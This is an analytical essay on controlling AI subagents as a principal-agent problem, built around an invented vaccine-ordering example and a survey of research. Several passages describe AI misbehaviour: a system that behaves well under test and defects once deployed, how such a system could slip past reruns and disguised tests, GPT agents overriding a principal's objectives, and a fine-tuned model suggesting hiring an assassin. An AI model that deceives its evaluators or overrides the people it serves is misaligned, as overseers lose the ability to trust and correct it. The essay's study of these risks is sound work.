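# Controlling delegated subagents whose rationality or goals are uncertain

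## Delegation and the two ways a subagent can go wrong

In delegation, one party hands a task to another, which then acts on its behalf. Economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent, and a principal-agent problem arises wherever the agent may fail to do what the principal wants. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) lists as examples shareholders and the executive who runs their company, citizens and the people they elect, a car owner and a mechanic, and a homeowner and an estate agent. The mechanic gains from repairs the car does not need, and the estate agent gains from a quick sale, even at a lower price.

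A person or institution can now give a job to an AI system, which can split it and delegate the parts to other AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a supervisor assigns subtasks to specialised agents, collects their outputs and combines them into one result, for instance by a vote. The principal is the person, institution or AI system that delegates the task and whose aims the work should serve. A subagent is an engineered agent that acts on a task a principal has delegated to it. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the outcome delegation produced.

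A subagent can go wrong by pursuing something other than the principal's aim (goal error) or by pursuing its own aim badly or inconsistently (rationality error). The two errors need different remedies, so the principal wants to know which one it faces. But it usually sees only the results, which mix the effects of both.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Conflicting aims do not cause agency loss by themselves. LaCroix, drawing on the economists Laffont and Martimort, explains that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, even if the agent would prefer something else. A car owner who understood engines as well as the mechanic and watched all the work would not pay for needless repairs.

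What the principal cannot see is either hidden information or hidden action. Hidden information is what the agent knows before the work starts and the principal does not, above all the agent's own competence and aims. It causes the problem economists call adverse selection. Hidden action is what the agent does out of the principal's sight after the work starts, and the problem it causes is called moral hazard.

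Subagents built on large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) have plenty of both, and Rauba and colleagues give three reasons. First, the model works from a limited window of text, and the supervisor doesn't know what it has read but left out of its report. Second, the model's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, which a supervisor could read out but could hardly interpret. Third, the explanation the supervisor receives is typically composed after the decision, while the reasoning that produced the decision stays inside the model or comes out only in part. None of this requires any intent to conceal. A principal could log everything a subagent reads and does, but reviewing the logs takes much of the labour that delegation was supposed to save.

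### A purchase with two kinds of error

Suppose a regional health authority lets a subagent decide how many doses of a vaccine to buy. (The case and its figures are invented.) Call the right amount θ: the number the authority would choose if it knew everything that bears on its own aims. The subagent orders

θ + b + ε

where b is a constant lean, the same in every order, and ε is a random error that changes from one order to the next. The random error has mean zero, so it pushes up as often and as far as it pushes down, and it has variance s², so that s is its typical size.

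The order misses the right amount by b + ε. Let the loss be the square of the miss, which makes a surplus count as much as a shortage and makes a miss twice as large count four times as much. Then

loss = (b + ε)² = b² + 2bε + ε²

Now average over many orders. The first term is a constant and stays as it is. The middle term averages to zero, because ε does. The last term averages to s², since that is what the variance of an error with mean zero is. So

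expected loss = b² + s²

Suppose one subagent orders 30 doses too many on average, with a random error of 10, and another orders 10 too many on average, with a random error of 30. Both have an expected loss of 1,000. If an authority could learn the first subagent's average error, it could subtract 30 doses from every order and reduce the expected loss to 100. Subtracting 10 doses from each of the second subagent's orders would only reduce its expected loss to 900.

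But the authority does not know the lean b. It does not know θ either, which is why it needed the subagent. When it sees an order for 1,030 doses, it cannot tell whether the region needs 1,000, 1,030 or 1,060. In this example, the hidden information is θ and b, and the hidden action is whether the subagent checked the stock in the hospitals' refrigerators or guessed.

Squaring the miss is a simplification. If a shortage kills people and a surplus only wastes money, the authority would want to err upwards, and that margin belongs in θ, not in b. Even without this simplification, a lean and a scatter add up differently over many purchases. Over 100 orders, the second subagent's lean of 10 adds up to 1,000 doses too many. Its random errors, if they are independent of one another, partly cancel, and their total has a typical size of only 300. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make the corresponding point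 in *An Economy of AI Agents* about markets in which AI systems shop for people. Prices can still reflect what people want so long as each buyer is small and the shopping mistakes are independent with mean zero. A shared bias towards certain marketplaces, or a third party who manipulates the choices, breaks that condition.

### Which term belongs to which error

The lean b usually represents goal error. A subagent trained with heavier penalties for shortages than for waste will order too much every time, because the same preference affects every order. The variance s² usually represents rationality error. The subagent might misread a table in one order and forget a clinic in the next, so its errors have no consistent direction.

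The match is inexact, and it fails in both directions. A subagent might have exactly the authority's aim but count one large clinic twice, under its old name and its new one. It would then over-order by the same amount each time. This looks like b in the record, so an authority that reads b as a sign of bad aims will look for a motive when the cause is a faulty list.

Conversely, goals that change with the context can look like random error. Suppose a subagent leans 30 doses high when the request mentions patients and 30 low when it mentions the budget, and both kinds of request are equally common. The average lean is zero and its variance is 900. To an outside observer, the orders look like those of an honest but careless subagent with a random error of 30. In general, if the lean varies around an average b with variance v, independently of the random error, the expected loss is b² + v +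 s², and the principal can learn only the sum v + s² from the orders alone, not the two terms separately.

Both confusions are plausible with present systems. Hadfield and Koh report several experiments in which language models behave much like the textbook economic agent, choosing as if to maximise expected utility, but they also cite recent work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that disputes whether the models have stable preferences at all. On reasoning, they cite tests in which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on strategic economic problems. That figure is old for this field, and they warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Better reasoning should make a subagent's choices less erratic, but it has no obvious effect on any consistent bias in them.

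### How an engineered subagent differs from an employee

An employer takes a worker's motives largely as given and works around them with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, but the builder of a subagent has some influence over the motives themselves. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it, for example by rewarding outputs that human raters would score highly or that fit a set of written principles. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying such rewards to writing contracts because both are always incomplete. As a result, even when a system is clearly optimising something, nobody can be sure what. They cite a model that researchers trained further to write security holes into code. It did so, but it also began suggesting that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Training therefore partly determines a model's motives, and sometimes produces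 motives that nobody chose. Most principals, however, do not build their subagents. The health authority would rent a model that a company had trained for many customers, and would have to accept whatever tendencies it had.

Software is also easy to copy and run again. The authority can put the same request to the same subagent a hundred times, or give it old requests whose right answers are now known. An employer can't do this with a clerk, who would remember the earlier requests. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk*, point out that an abundance of copies should also sharpen competition between agents and so limit what any of them can extract from the principal. That reasoning requires agents that differ in the relevant respect. A thousand copies of one subagent would all have the same bias, so competition among them would not give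 the authority an unbiased alternative.

Most of the economics of agency concerns how to tie pay to results, but a subagent needs no wage. According to Carlier and Davidson, it works because that is its default behaviour. They do not think this changes much, since a principal can offer another resource instead of money, such as computing power that the system could use for its own purposes. This works only if the system values the resource. Otherwise, the principal has to rely on training or on limits to the system's discretion, meaning the decisions it may take without asking.

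The last difference is that a subagent may outthink its principal. An employee often knows more than the employer about a particular job, but the employer can usually follow an explanation and can hire another expert to check it. If a subagent is capable enough, its principal may be unable to do either.

### The second principal-agent problem and robust delegation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built his account of controlling advanced AI on that last difference. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two problems, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* calls the first and second principal-agent problems. The first is between the sponsors of an AI project and the engineers they hire, and the second is between the developers and the AI they build. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), describes the first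 problem as standard and the second as unique, because the developers may lose the ability to make the system serve their aims once it passes some threshold of intelligence. Bostrom concludes that any method of control has to be in place before that point, because afterwards the system might hold a decisive advantage over the people who would apply it.

Trial periods, an employer's usual safeguard, may be misleading here. A system that understood its situation could behave as intended throughout training and then behave differently after deployment, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. In the purchasing example, the subagent would show a lean of zero in every test order and a nonzero lean in real orders. Bostrom was writing about machines far beyond human ability, and his conclusion about timing depends on that. But the underlying difficulty arises whenever the subagent is better at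 the task than the principal is at judging it, and principals often delegate because the subagent is better at the task.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, state the problem more abstractly and call it robust delegation. An initial agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that will help with the initial agent's goals. In one sense the initial agent has all the power, because it decides exactly what successor to make, but in another the successor does, because it is far more intelligent. Examples include a human building an AI system, an AI system that has to trust its own future self, and the harder case of an AI system building something more intelligent than itself. Demski and Garrabrant also see the difficulty in royal succession and in organisations that must keep their purpose over time.

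Delegation is hard for two reasons. The initial agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down. It also delegates to avoid doing all the work itself, so the successor must be free to learn things and use skills that the initial agent lacks. The initial agent therefore has to trust a successor whose specific actions it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant call a theory of such trust Vingean reflection. Attempts to build one run into two problems. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning becomes logically inconsistent, as a consequence of Löb's theorem. An agent that trusts without grounds may put a task off forever, believing that its later self will do it. The formal results they could cite in 2019 covered only restricted kinds of decision-maker, such as one that stops at a good-enough option.

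Even a successor that only wants to help also has a hard job. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to an adult trying to serve a toddler's goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have goals in any strict sense, may think in categories that make no sense, and will seem to want almost anything if the adult frames the question cleverly enough.

The formula θ + b + ε in the purchasing example assumes that there is a right amount to buy. If the health authority has never decided whether the doses should also cover seasonal workers, or how to weigh a shortage next month against an epidemic in ten years, then θ has no definite value. Neither does the lean b, which is measured from θ. For most purchases a rough θ is good enough. But as the task widens from "order the vaccine" to "look after public health", more of what looks like error in the subagent's goals is the principal's own indecision.

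### Whether the economics of agency applies to AI

Delegating work to an AI can be seen as a principal-agent problem, which economists have studied for decades. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) argued that their research is reassuring. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described two ways humans might lose control. In the first, machine learning makes society very good at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as higher profits or fewer recorded complaints, and these measures drift away from what people care about. In the second, systems that seek influence for themselves spread, pass whatever tests people set, and at some point stop cooperating.

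Hanson read this as a forecast of enormous agency failure. When the principal and rival agents cannot see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn rents, which are payments beyond the cost of its services, and the principal can end up with less than it wanted. Hanson found it plausible that the rents and the shortfall both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. A principal who got twice as much from its agents would then lose about twice as much to them and still come out ahead. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to grow faster than the gains until people were worse off than with no AI. Hanson wrote that economists have found many things that make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who have no close substitutes and agents who can coordinate with one another, but that intelligence is not one of them. Their models typically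 assume perfectly rational agents and yield modest rents.

Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers, and doubted that cleverer ministers would leave the child worse off. In the terms of the purchasing example, a dull minister with a lean (b) of 10 and a random error (s) of 40 produces a loss of 10² + 40² = 1,700. A brilliant minister with the same lean and a random error of 5 produces a loss of 10² + 5² = 125, and would need a lean of about 41, four times the dull minister's, to be the worse choice. Hanson's intuition is therefore sound if intelligence shrinks s² and leaves b roughly unchanged. His opponents have to show that b grows quickly with ability. Demski and Garrabrant give one reason it might, which is that a stated target can track the real one well under weak optimisation but diverge from it under strong optimisation, with little or no warning. They don't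 estimate how often this happens or how large the divergence is.

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required extreme rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would enrich AI systems as a group and so give humanity a competitor. People would still be better off in absolute terms unless conflict followed, and Christiano compared their position to that of Americans as China rises. The harm would come later, from humanity's smaller share of influence over the future and possibly from open conflict. On this account, most of the loss falls outside the delegated task, so a model of rents leaves it out. Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson's reading was reasonable, given how Christiano first put it.

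In the scenario associated with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, the disaster does arise within the task, because a very capable system pursues the goal its designers gave it by a means they never thought of. Carlier and Davidson observe that in nearly all agency models, the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model without this assumption is easy to write. In his example, a principal rewards lower carbon dioxide and thinks only of carbon capture, but the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also lower it and would kill everyone, so the agent has an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett suspected that theorists pay such cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate, and he warned against reading their silence as proof that perverse incentives cannot arise. The formula for the vaccine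 order also leaves out unforeseen actions. It lets the subagent do nothing except name a number, so no value of b could represent a subagent securing its doses by cancelling a neighbouring region's order.

Carlier and Davidson's most serious general objection is that the models rarely give the principal more limited reasoning than the agent. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers that do. They don't describe the search in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, but according to a review of behavioural contract theory that they quote, researchers almost always make the principal the fully rational party. This suits the questions economists tend to ask. In work on exploitative contracts, for example, the principal is a capable firm and the agent is a customer who makes mistakes. A second objection is that the models are brittle. According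 to a standard textbook, the theory of hidden action yields very few general results about the best contract, so a change in the assumptions can change the answer, and we should not expect a single figure for how much AI agents will extract.

Stuart Armstrong had raised a different doubt in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. He argued that agency theory relies on institutions that detect and punish abuse, and that people cannot count on their institutions to do this with powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson give this less weight. They argue that contracts should hold while AI systems are about as clever as people, or where other powerful AI systems enforce them, and that people would soon stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. The last step looks weak because it assumes that people notice the failure in time and can do without the systems, and a hidden action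 is by definition one they may not notice.

Hanson disagreed, replying that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He had only said that the burden of argument falls on those who think the human-AI case is radically different. He argued that anyone can object to any theory by saying that its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions are sensitive to them. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, he noted, so if models without unawareness explained real agency badly, economists would have had strong reason to build better ones. He also rejected the claim that a model is useless because its conclusion follows directly from its premises, since this is true of supply and demand.

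He is right that "the assumptions differ" is a weak objection on its own. Carlier and Davidson go further and name the assumptions that matter, which are that the principal is at least as capable as the agent and that the list of the agent's options is complete. Both are in dispute, and a theory that assumes them cannot be evidence for them. Carlier and Davidson still think new agency models could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents would gather.

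In a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson presented *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), which tested agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task for a principal whose objectives conflicted with their own. Both kinds of agent overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour in a more nuanced way when the experimenters changed how much each side knew, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the dispositions it had from training. The textbook agent takes more for itself as the principal sees less. GPT-4, the more capable model, fitted that description less well, but one task with two models from 2023 cannot settle much.

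## Telling a subagent's goals from its mistakes

Suppose the health authority's subagent also picks the supplier for each order, and in the last ten orders it chose supplier B eight times and supplier A twice. At least three explanations could fit this record. The most obvious is that the subagent prefers B and sometimes slips. It may instead prefer A but have a fault, such as a misplaced minus sign in its code, that usually makes it pick the option it likes less. Or it may have no preference at all, only a habit from training of naming B four times in five.

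The authority needs to know which kind of subagent it has, because the same repair would affect each kind differently. If the authority makes the subagent's reasoning more reliable, a subagent that prefers B will order from B every time, but one that prefers A will switch to A. A subagent acting only from habit may not change.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is completely general. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what a human wants from what the human does, and asked whether this can succeed when nobody knows how rational the human is.

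They describe behaviour as a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. An observer cannot see the reward function R or the planner p that produce this policy. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

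For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that outputs π when given that reward function. One example is the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The theorem assumes deterministic policies, but the setting can imitate random-looking ones, so the result still applies to a subagent that places a mixture of eight orders of one kind and two of another.

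More observation doesn't help either, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have never come up. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which changes no choice. Others disappear if one watches a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments, but when the agent's rationality is unknown, they can remain and can do harm. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a machine does to serve an unknown reward function, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

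### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The usual response to such results is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. A program for a pair (p, R) becomes a program for the policy if we add the short instruction "apply p to R". So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then construct three pairs that are hardly more complex than the policy:

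- a planner that ignores its reward and outputs the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Three explanations of the supplier record are close to the simplest available: the subagent acted purely from habit, it got exactly what it wanted all ten times (including the two orders from A), or it got exactly what it hated all ten times. Nobody would accept any of these as an account of what the subagent wants.

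A similar trick reverses any sensible explanation. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The planner and reward pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R) and adds only two minus signs, so a goal cannot be distinguished from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

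These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which short programs can perform operations such as flipping a sign or applying a planner to a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because a sensible account of a person needs so much detail. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are rational, and a very long search for a simple recipe has failed.

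The theorem and the minus-sign argument do not depend on the agent being human, so they apply to subagents. The conjecture, however, relies on human messiness. A subagent that consisted of a short search program and a written goal might have a simple true explanation, but a large language model is nothing like that. Even for the simple subagent, the degenerate explanations would be about as simple as the true one, so simplicity would at best rank them equally.

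People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation. For example, we assume that few people work hard to get what they hate. A principal also needs normative assumptions to conclude anything about its subagent's goals, and the ones that work for people may not hold for a machine.

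### What a choice rate measures

One common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational: it usually picks the better option by its own lights, and its mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. For two suppliers, the standard formula is

P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(−ΔU/β))

Here ΔU is how much more the subagent values B than A, and β, a positive number, is the amount of noise. If ΔU is zero, the subagent picks B half the time. If ΔU is much larger than β, it picks B almost always. An 80% choice rate gives

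exp(−ΔU/β) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25

ΔU/β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

So the choice rate determines only the ratio of preference strength to noise, not the size of either. A subagent might value B over A by 139 euros with a noise of 100 euros, or by 139,000 euros with a noise of 100,000. Both subagents would choose B equally often at current prices. If B then raises its price by 1,000 euros, and the subagents care about price, the one with the weak preference will almost never choose B again, while the one with the strong preference will still choose B in about 80% of orders.

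The formula also excludes two of the three explanations by assumption. If β could be negative, ΔU = −1.39 and β = −1 would also give 80%, which describes a subagent that prefers A but tends to pick the option it values less. The other excluded explanation is habit, which doesn't depend on ΔU.

The formula is unrealistic even as a model of mistakes, because it assumes they are random. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people err systematically, and that repeated errors in the same direction distort an inference based on this assumption. If the subagent is reading an old price list on which B looks cheaper, it will repeatedly choose B, and anyone applying the formula will mistake that error for a preference for B.

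Ten orders are also too few for the authority to be sure that the subagent leans towards B at all. Eight out of ten is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true choice rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### What a principal can add with an engineered subagent

If the subagent is software, the authority can fix the small sample by running the same request a thousand times, which would estimate an 80% choice rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Reruns also help with a problem from the vaccine orders, where a subagent that orders more when a request mentions patients and less when it mentions the budget looks merely careless. If the authority keeps the wording fixed, the answers vary only because of random error. If it then changes the wording and the average moves, the subagent's aim, or at least its behaviour, depends on the context. All of this assumes that the runs are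 independent draws from the same system, with the same version and settings and no memory of earlier runs. Even then, more runs only make the estimate of ΔU/β more exact and don't separate ΔU from β.

The authority can separate ΔU from β by changing the stakes. If it tells the subagent that A has become 1,000 euros cheaper, and B's share falls from 80% to 50%, the discount has exactly cancelled the preference, so ΔU was 1,000 euros and β is 1,000/1.39, or about 720 euros. If B's share falls only to 75%, β is about 3,480 euros and ΔU about 4,820. This works if the subagent values a euro saved as one euro, if its noise stays the same when the prices change, and if it doesn't recognise the test. The test depends most on the assumption about euros, because a subagent that wanted to waste money but tended to choose the option it valued less would respond to every price exactly as a thrifty one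 does.

Knowledge of training can support that assumption. Whoever trained the subagent knows which outputs were rewarded, and so has reason to expect some goals more than others. But this assumes that training produced the goal it rewarded. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that learned to write insecure code and then also suggested hiring an assassin, which suggests that the assumption is unreliable. An authority that rents its subagent also usually has no training records.

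Finally, the operator can look inside the subagent. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from a model's internal activity. If the probe predicts well, the model contains information about the quantity. To conclude that the quantity drives the model's choices, researchers have to either assume that the model uses this information or change the internal activity and see whether the choices change too. They also need examples labeled with the correct value of the quantity to fit the probe. If those labels come from the model's own choices, any ambiguity in the choices carries over to the probe.

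### How much of a model's error is random

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models fail in a consistent way or at random by asking a model each question at least 30 times. They split the error into squared bias and variance, as in b² + s² for the vaccine orders. (For multiple-choice questions they used a corresponding split for probabilities.) They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model errs the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. The vaccine subagent with a lean of 30 doses and a random error of 10 would score 0.1, and the one with a lean of 10 and a random error of 30 would score 0.9.

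The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to things like its own survival.

In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question that had longer and shorter reasoning. The answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

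Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate throughout, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random as those of smaller models or more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased.

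Averaging several answers is a known way to reduce random error. Averaging o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 made the variance inversely proportional to the group size but left the bias unchanged. However, averaging requires several attempts from the same starting point, and a subagent that has already placed an order cannot go back and place it again.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's incoherence score measures variance as a share of the error, not how large the error is. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly errs at all. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would still be safer, because any unintended goal would not be consistent across copies or over time. That seems right when the bias is tiny. But a vaccine subagent with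 a bias of 30 and a random error of 90 would also score 0.9, and its bias would add up over many orders while its random errors partly cancelled. A principal checking for goal error therefore has to look at the bias itself.

RobertM also argued that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a wrong aim. The small networks miss the lowest point because they are too weak to find it, not because they have a different target. Similarly, most consistent errors on a science exam probably come from misconceptions rather than goals. This objection limits what a principal can take from the paper more than any other, because the paper's bias term includes both goal errors and consistent rationality errors.

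RobertM read most of the experiments as showing that as models get larger, their errors become more consistent or stay the same. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that more capable systems were more incoherent in two of the three main settings. Neither of those two is strong evidence about large models. One is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which eleven people ranked 60 machine-learning models, organisms, famous humans and institutions, some people by intelligence and the others by coherence. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another member of the team accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

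The finding about long reasoning is more robust, though its cause is uncertain. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The extra scatter in longer attempts would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. The experiments don't rule this out. Either way, the correlation gives a principal reason to expect more scatter from a subagent that has worked at length on a similar task.

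All of these tasks have a known right answer, and bias can't be defined without one. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could only measure how much the answers varied. In one example, which they chose because its answers were among the most varied, Claude Sonnet 4 was given a two-option question about being disconnected, and its choice changed from run to run. A principal that asked only once would have recorded a definite attitude that the model didn't have.

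Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that as models improve it would dominate where objectives are poorly chosen. We can therefore learn little from their results about how often a subagent has learned to pursue something its principal never wanted.

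### Whether a model's choices fit any goal

A different approach is to ask whether a model's choices are consistent enough to come from a goal of any kind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed them in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked which state each model would prefer, putting every pair in both orders. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that

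P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. This is a close relative of the noisy-choice formula and has the same gap. If we multiply every μ and every σ by ten, no predicted choice changes. The fit can show that a model cares more about one difference than about another, but not how much it cares in any absolute sense.

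More capable models were more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. An agent choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, and the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

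Many small choices can also reveal preferences that a direct question does not. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this when asked. A health authority would want to know if a subagent that allocates vaccines had such a preference.

However, consistent choices do not show what a subagent's goal is. A subagent that always picked the option it liked less would have just as few cycles as one that always picked its favourite. Mazeika and colleagues found that linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. But they trained the probes on the same preference data, so the probes cannot be used to choose between explanations that fit those data. It is also unclear whether the answers carry over to action. A model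 gives up nothing by naming a painting, and even on questions like this the largest models often named something other than the option with the highest fitted utility.

The order of the options can also affect a subagent's choice. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always names the first option counts as indifferent. This is a sensible way to estimate a preference, but if an authority always lists supplier A first, the "indifferent" subagent will buy from A every time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests with investment portfolios. Several models were coherent about the economic content but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed.

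Economists have a stricter test based on budgets. Suppose a subagent buys bundle X when it could have afforded bundle Y, and later, at different prices, buys Y when X would have cost less. No stable goal explains both purchases if the subagent prefers more of each good to less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids all contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. Afriat's efficiency index (CCEI) measures how close a set of purchases comes to satisfying GARP, on a scale from 0 to 1. An index of 0.95 means, roughly, that the contradictions disappear if we allow the buyer to waste 5% of its budget.

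*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budget tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food, which is higher than people score in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which leaves an agent fewer chances to contradict itself than real purchasing would. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models all scored significantly higher than simulated agents that chose at random, but beating random choice is a low standard for a subagent with a budget.

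A low score on such a test would show that the subagent reasons badly or that its goals shift. A high score suggests only that its rationality error is low, because a subagent that consistently bought whatever profited one supplier could score a perfect 1.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A subagent that is able to do a task may also fail because it doesn't put in the effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a given goal. The evaluation measures a model's abilities on subtasks, then compares them with the model's performance on a larger task that combines those subtasks. The tasks involve gathering information, making a cognitive effort and carrying out a plan.

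Suppose the supplier subagent finds the current prices in 95% of attempts and compares two prices correctly in 95%. If it used both skills on every order, it would choose the cheaper supplier at least 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If it does so only 60% of the time, something else is contributing to the shortfall. The subagent may not be trying to find the cheaper supplier, but the shortfall could also be a rationality error, because combining the steps may be a separate skill that the subtasks don't measure.

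*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes combining behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal representations. The evaluators first test an agent's capability. They then change its environment in controlled ways and give it tasks with several goals, to see whether its behaviour still serves the goal they have in mind. This is a good way to expose habits. For example, if the supplier subagent merely tends to name the second option, swapping the suppliers' positions will reveal it. But the evaluators must propose the goal themselves, and the more candidates they allow, the closer they come to the position of Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, for whom every goal fits the behaviour.

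### From the test to the job

Even a well-designed test's results may not hold under other conditions. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which language models satisfied GARP much less often after they were given a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". Subagents commonly work under such instructions, so a score for the bare model may overstate the rationality of the subagent that a principal uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also warns that results in this area vary with the prompt, model, version and domain. An authority that has tested its subagent would therefore have to test it again after an update.

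Researchers disagree about whether these results carry over to more capable systems. Sohl-Dickstein defends extrapolating from them because regularities in small systems have often held in large ones. He expects such measurements to predict the errors of superhuman systems better than thought experiments do. The UK's AI Security Institute is less confident. Its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes the behaviour of powerful systems with limited rationality as an open problem, for which the best available predictions combine extrapolation from existing models with calculations of what an ideal or computationally limited agent would do.

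RobertM complained that *The Hot Mess of AI* assumes away systems that deceive. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system would appear as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias would appear only if the system did this while someone was measuring. A subagent that behaved well in tests and turned on the authority only when given real orders, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would also pass the reruns and the altered stakes. The authority can make tests harder to recognise by mixing old orders, whose right answers it now knows, in with new ones. This helps as long as the subagent cannot tell which orders are old, but a more capable subagent is more likely to work that out.

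## Rewards and limits set before the work begins

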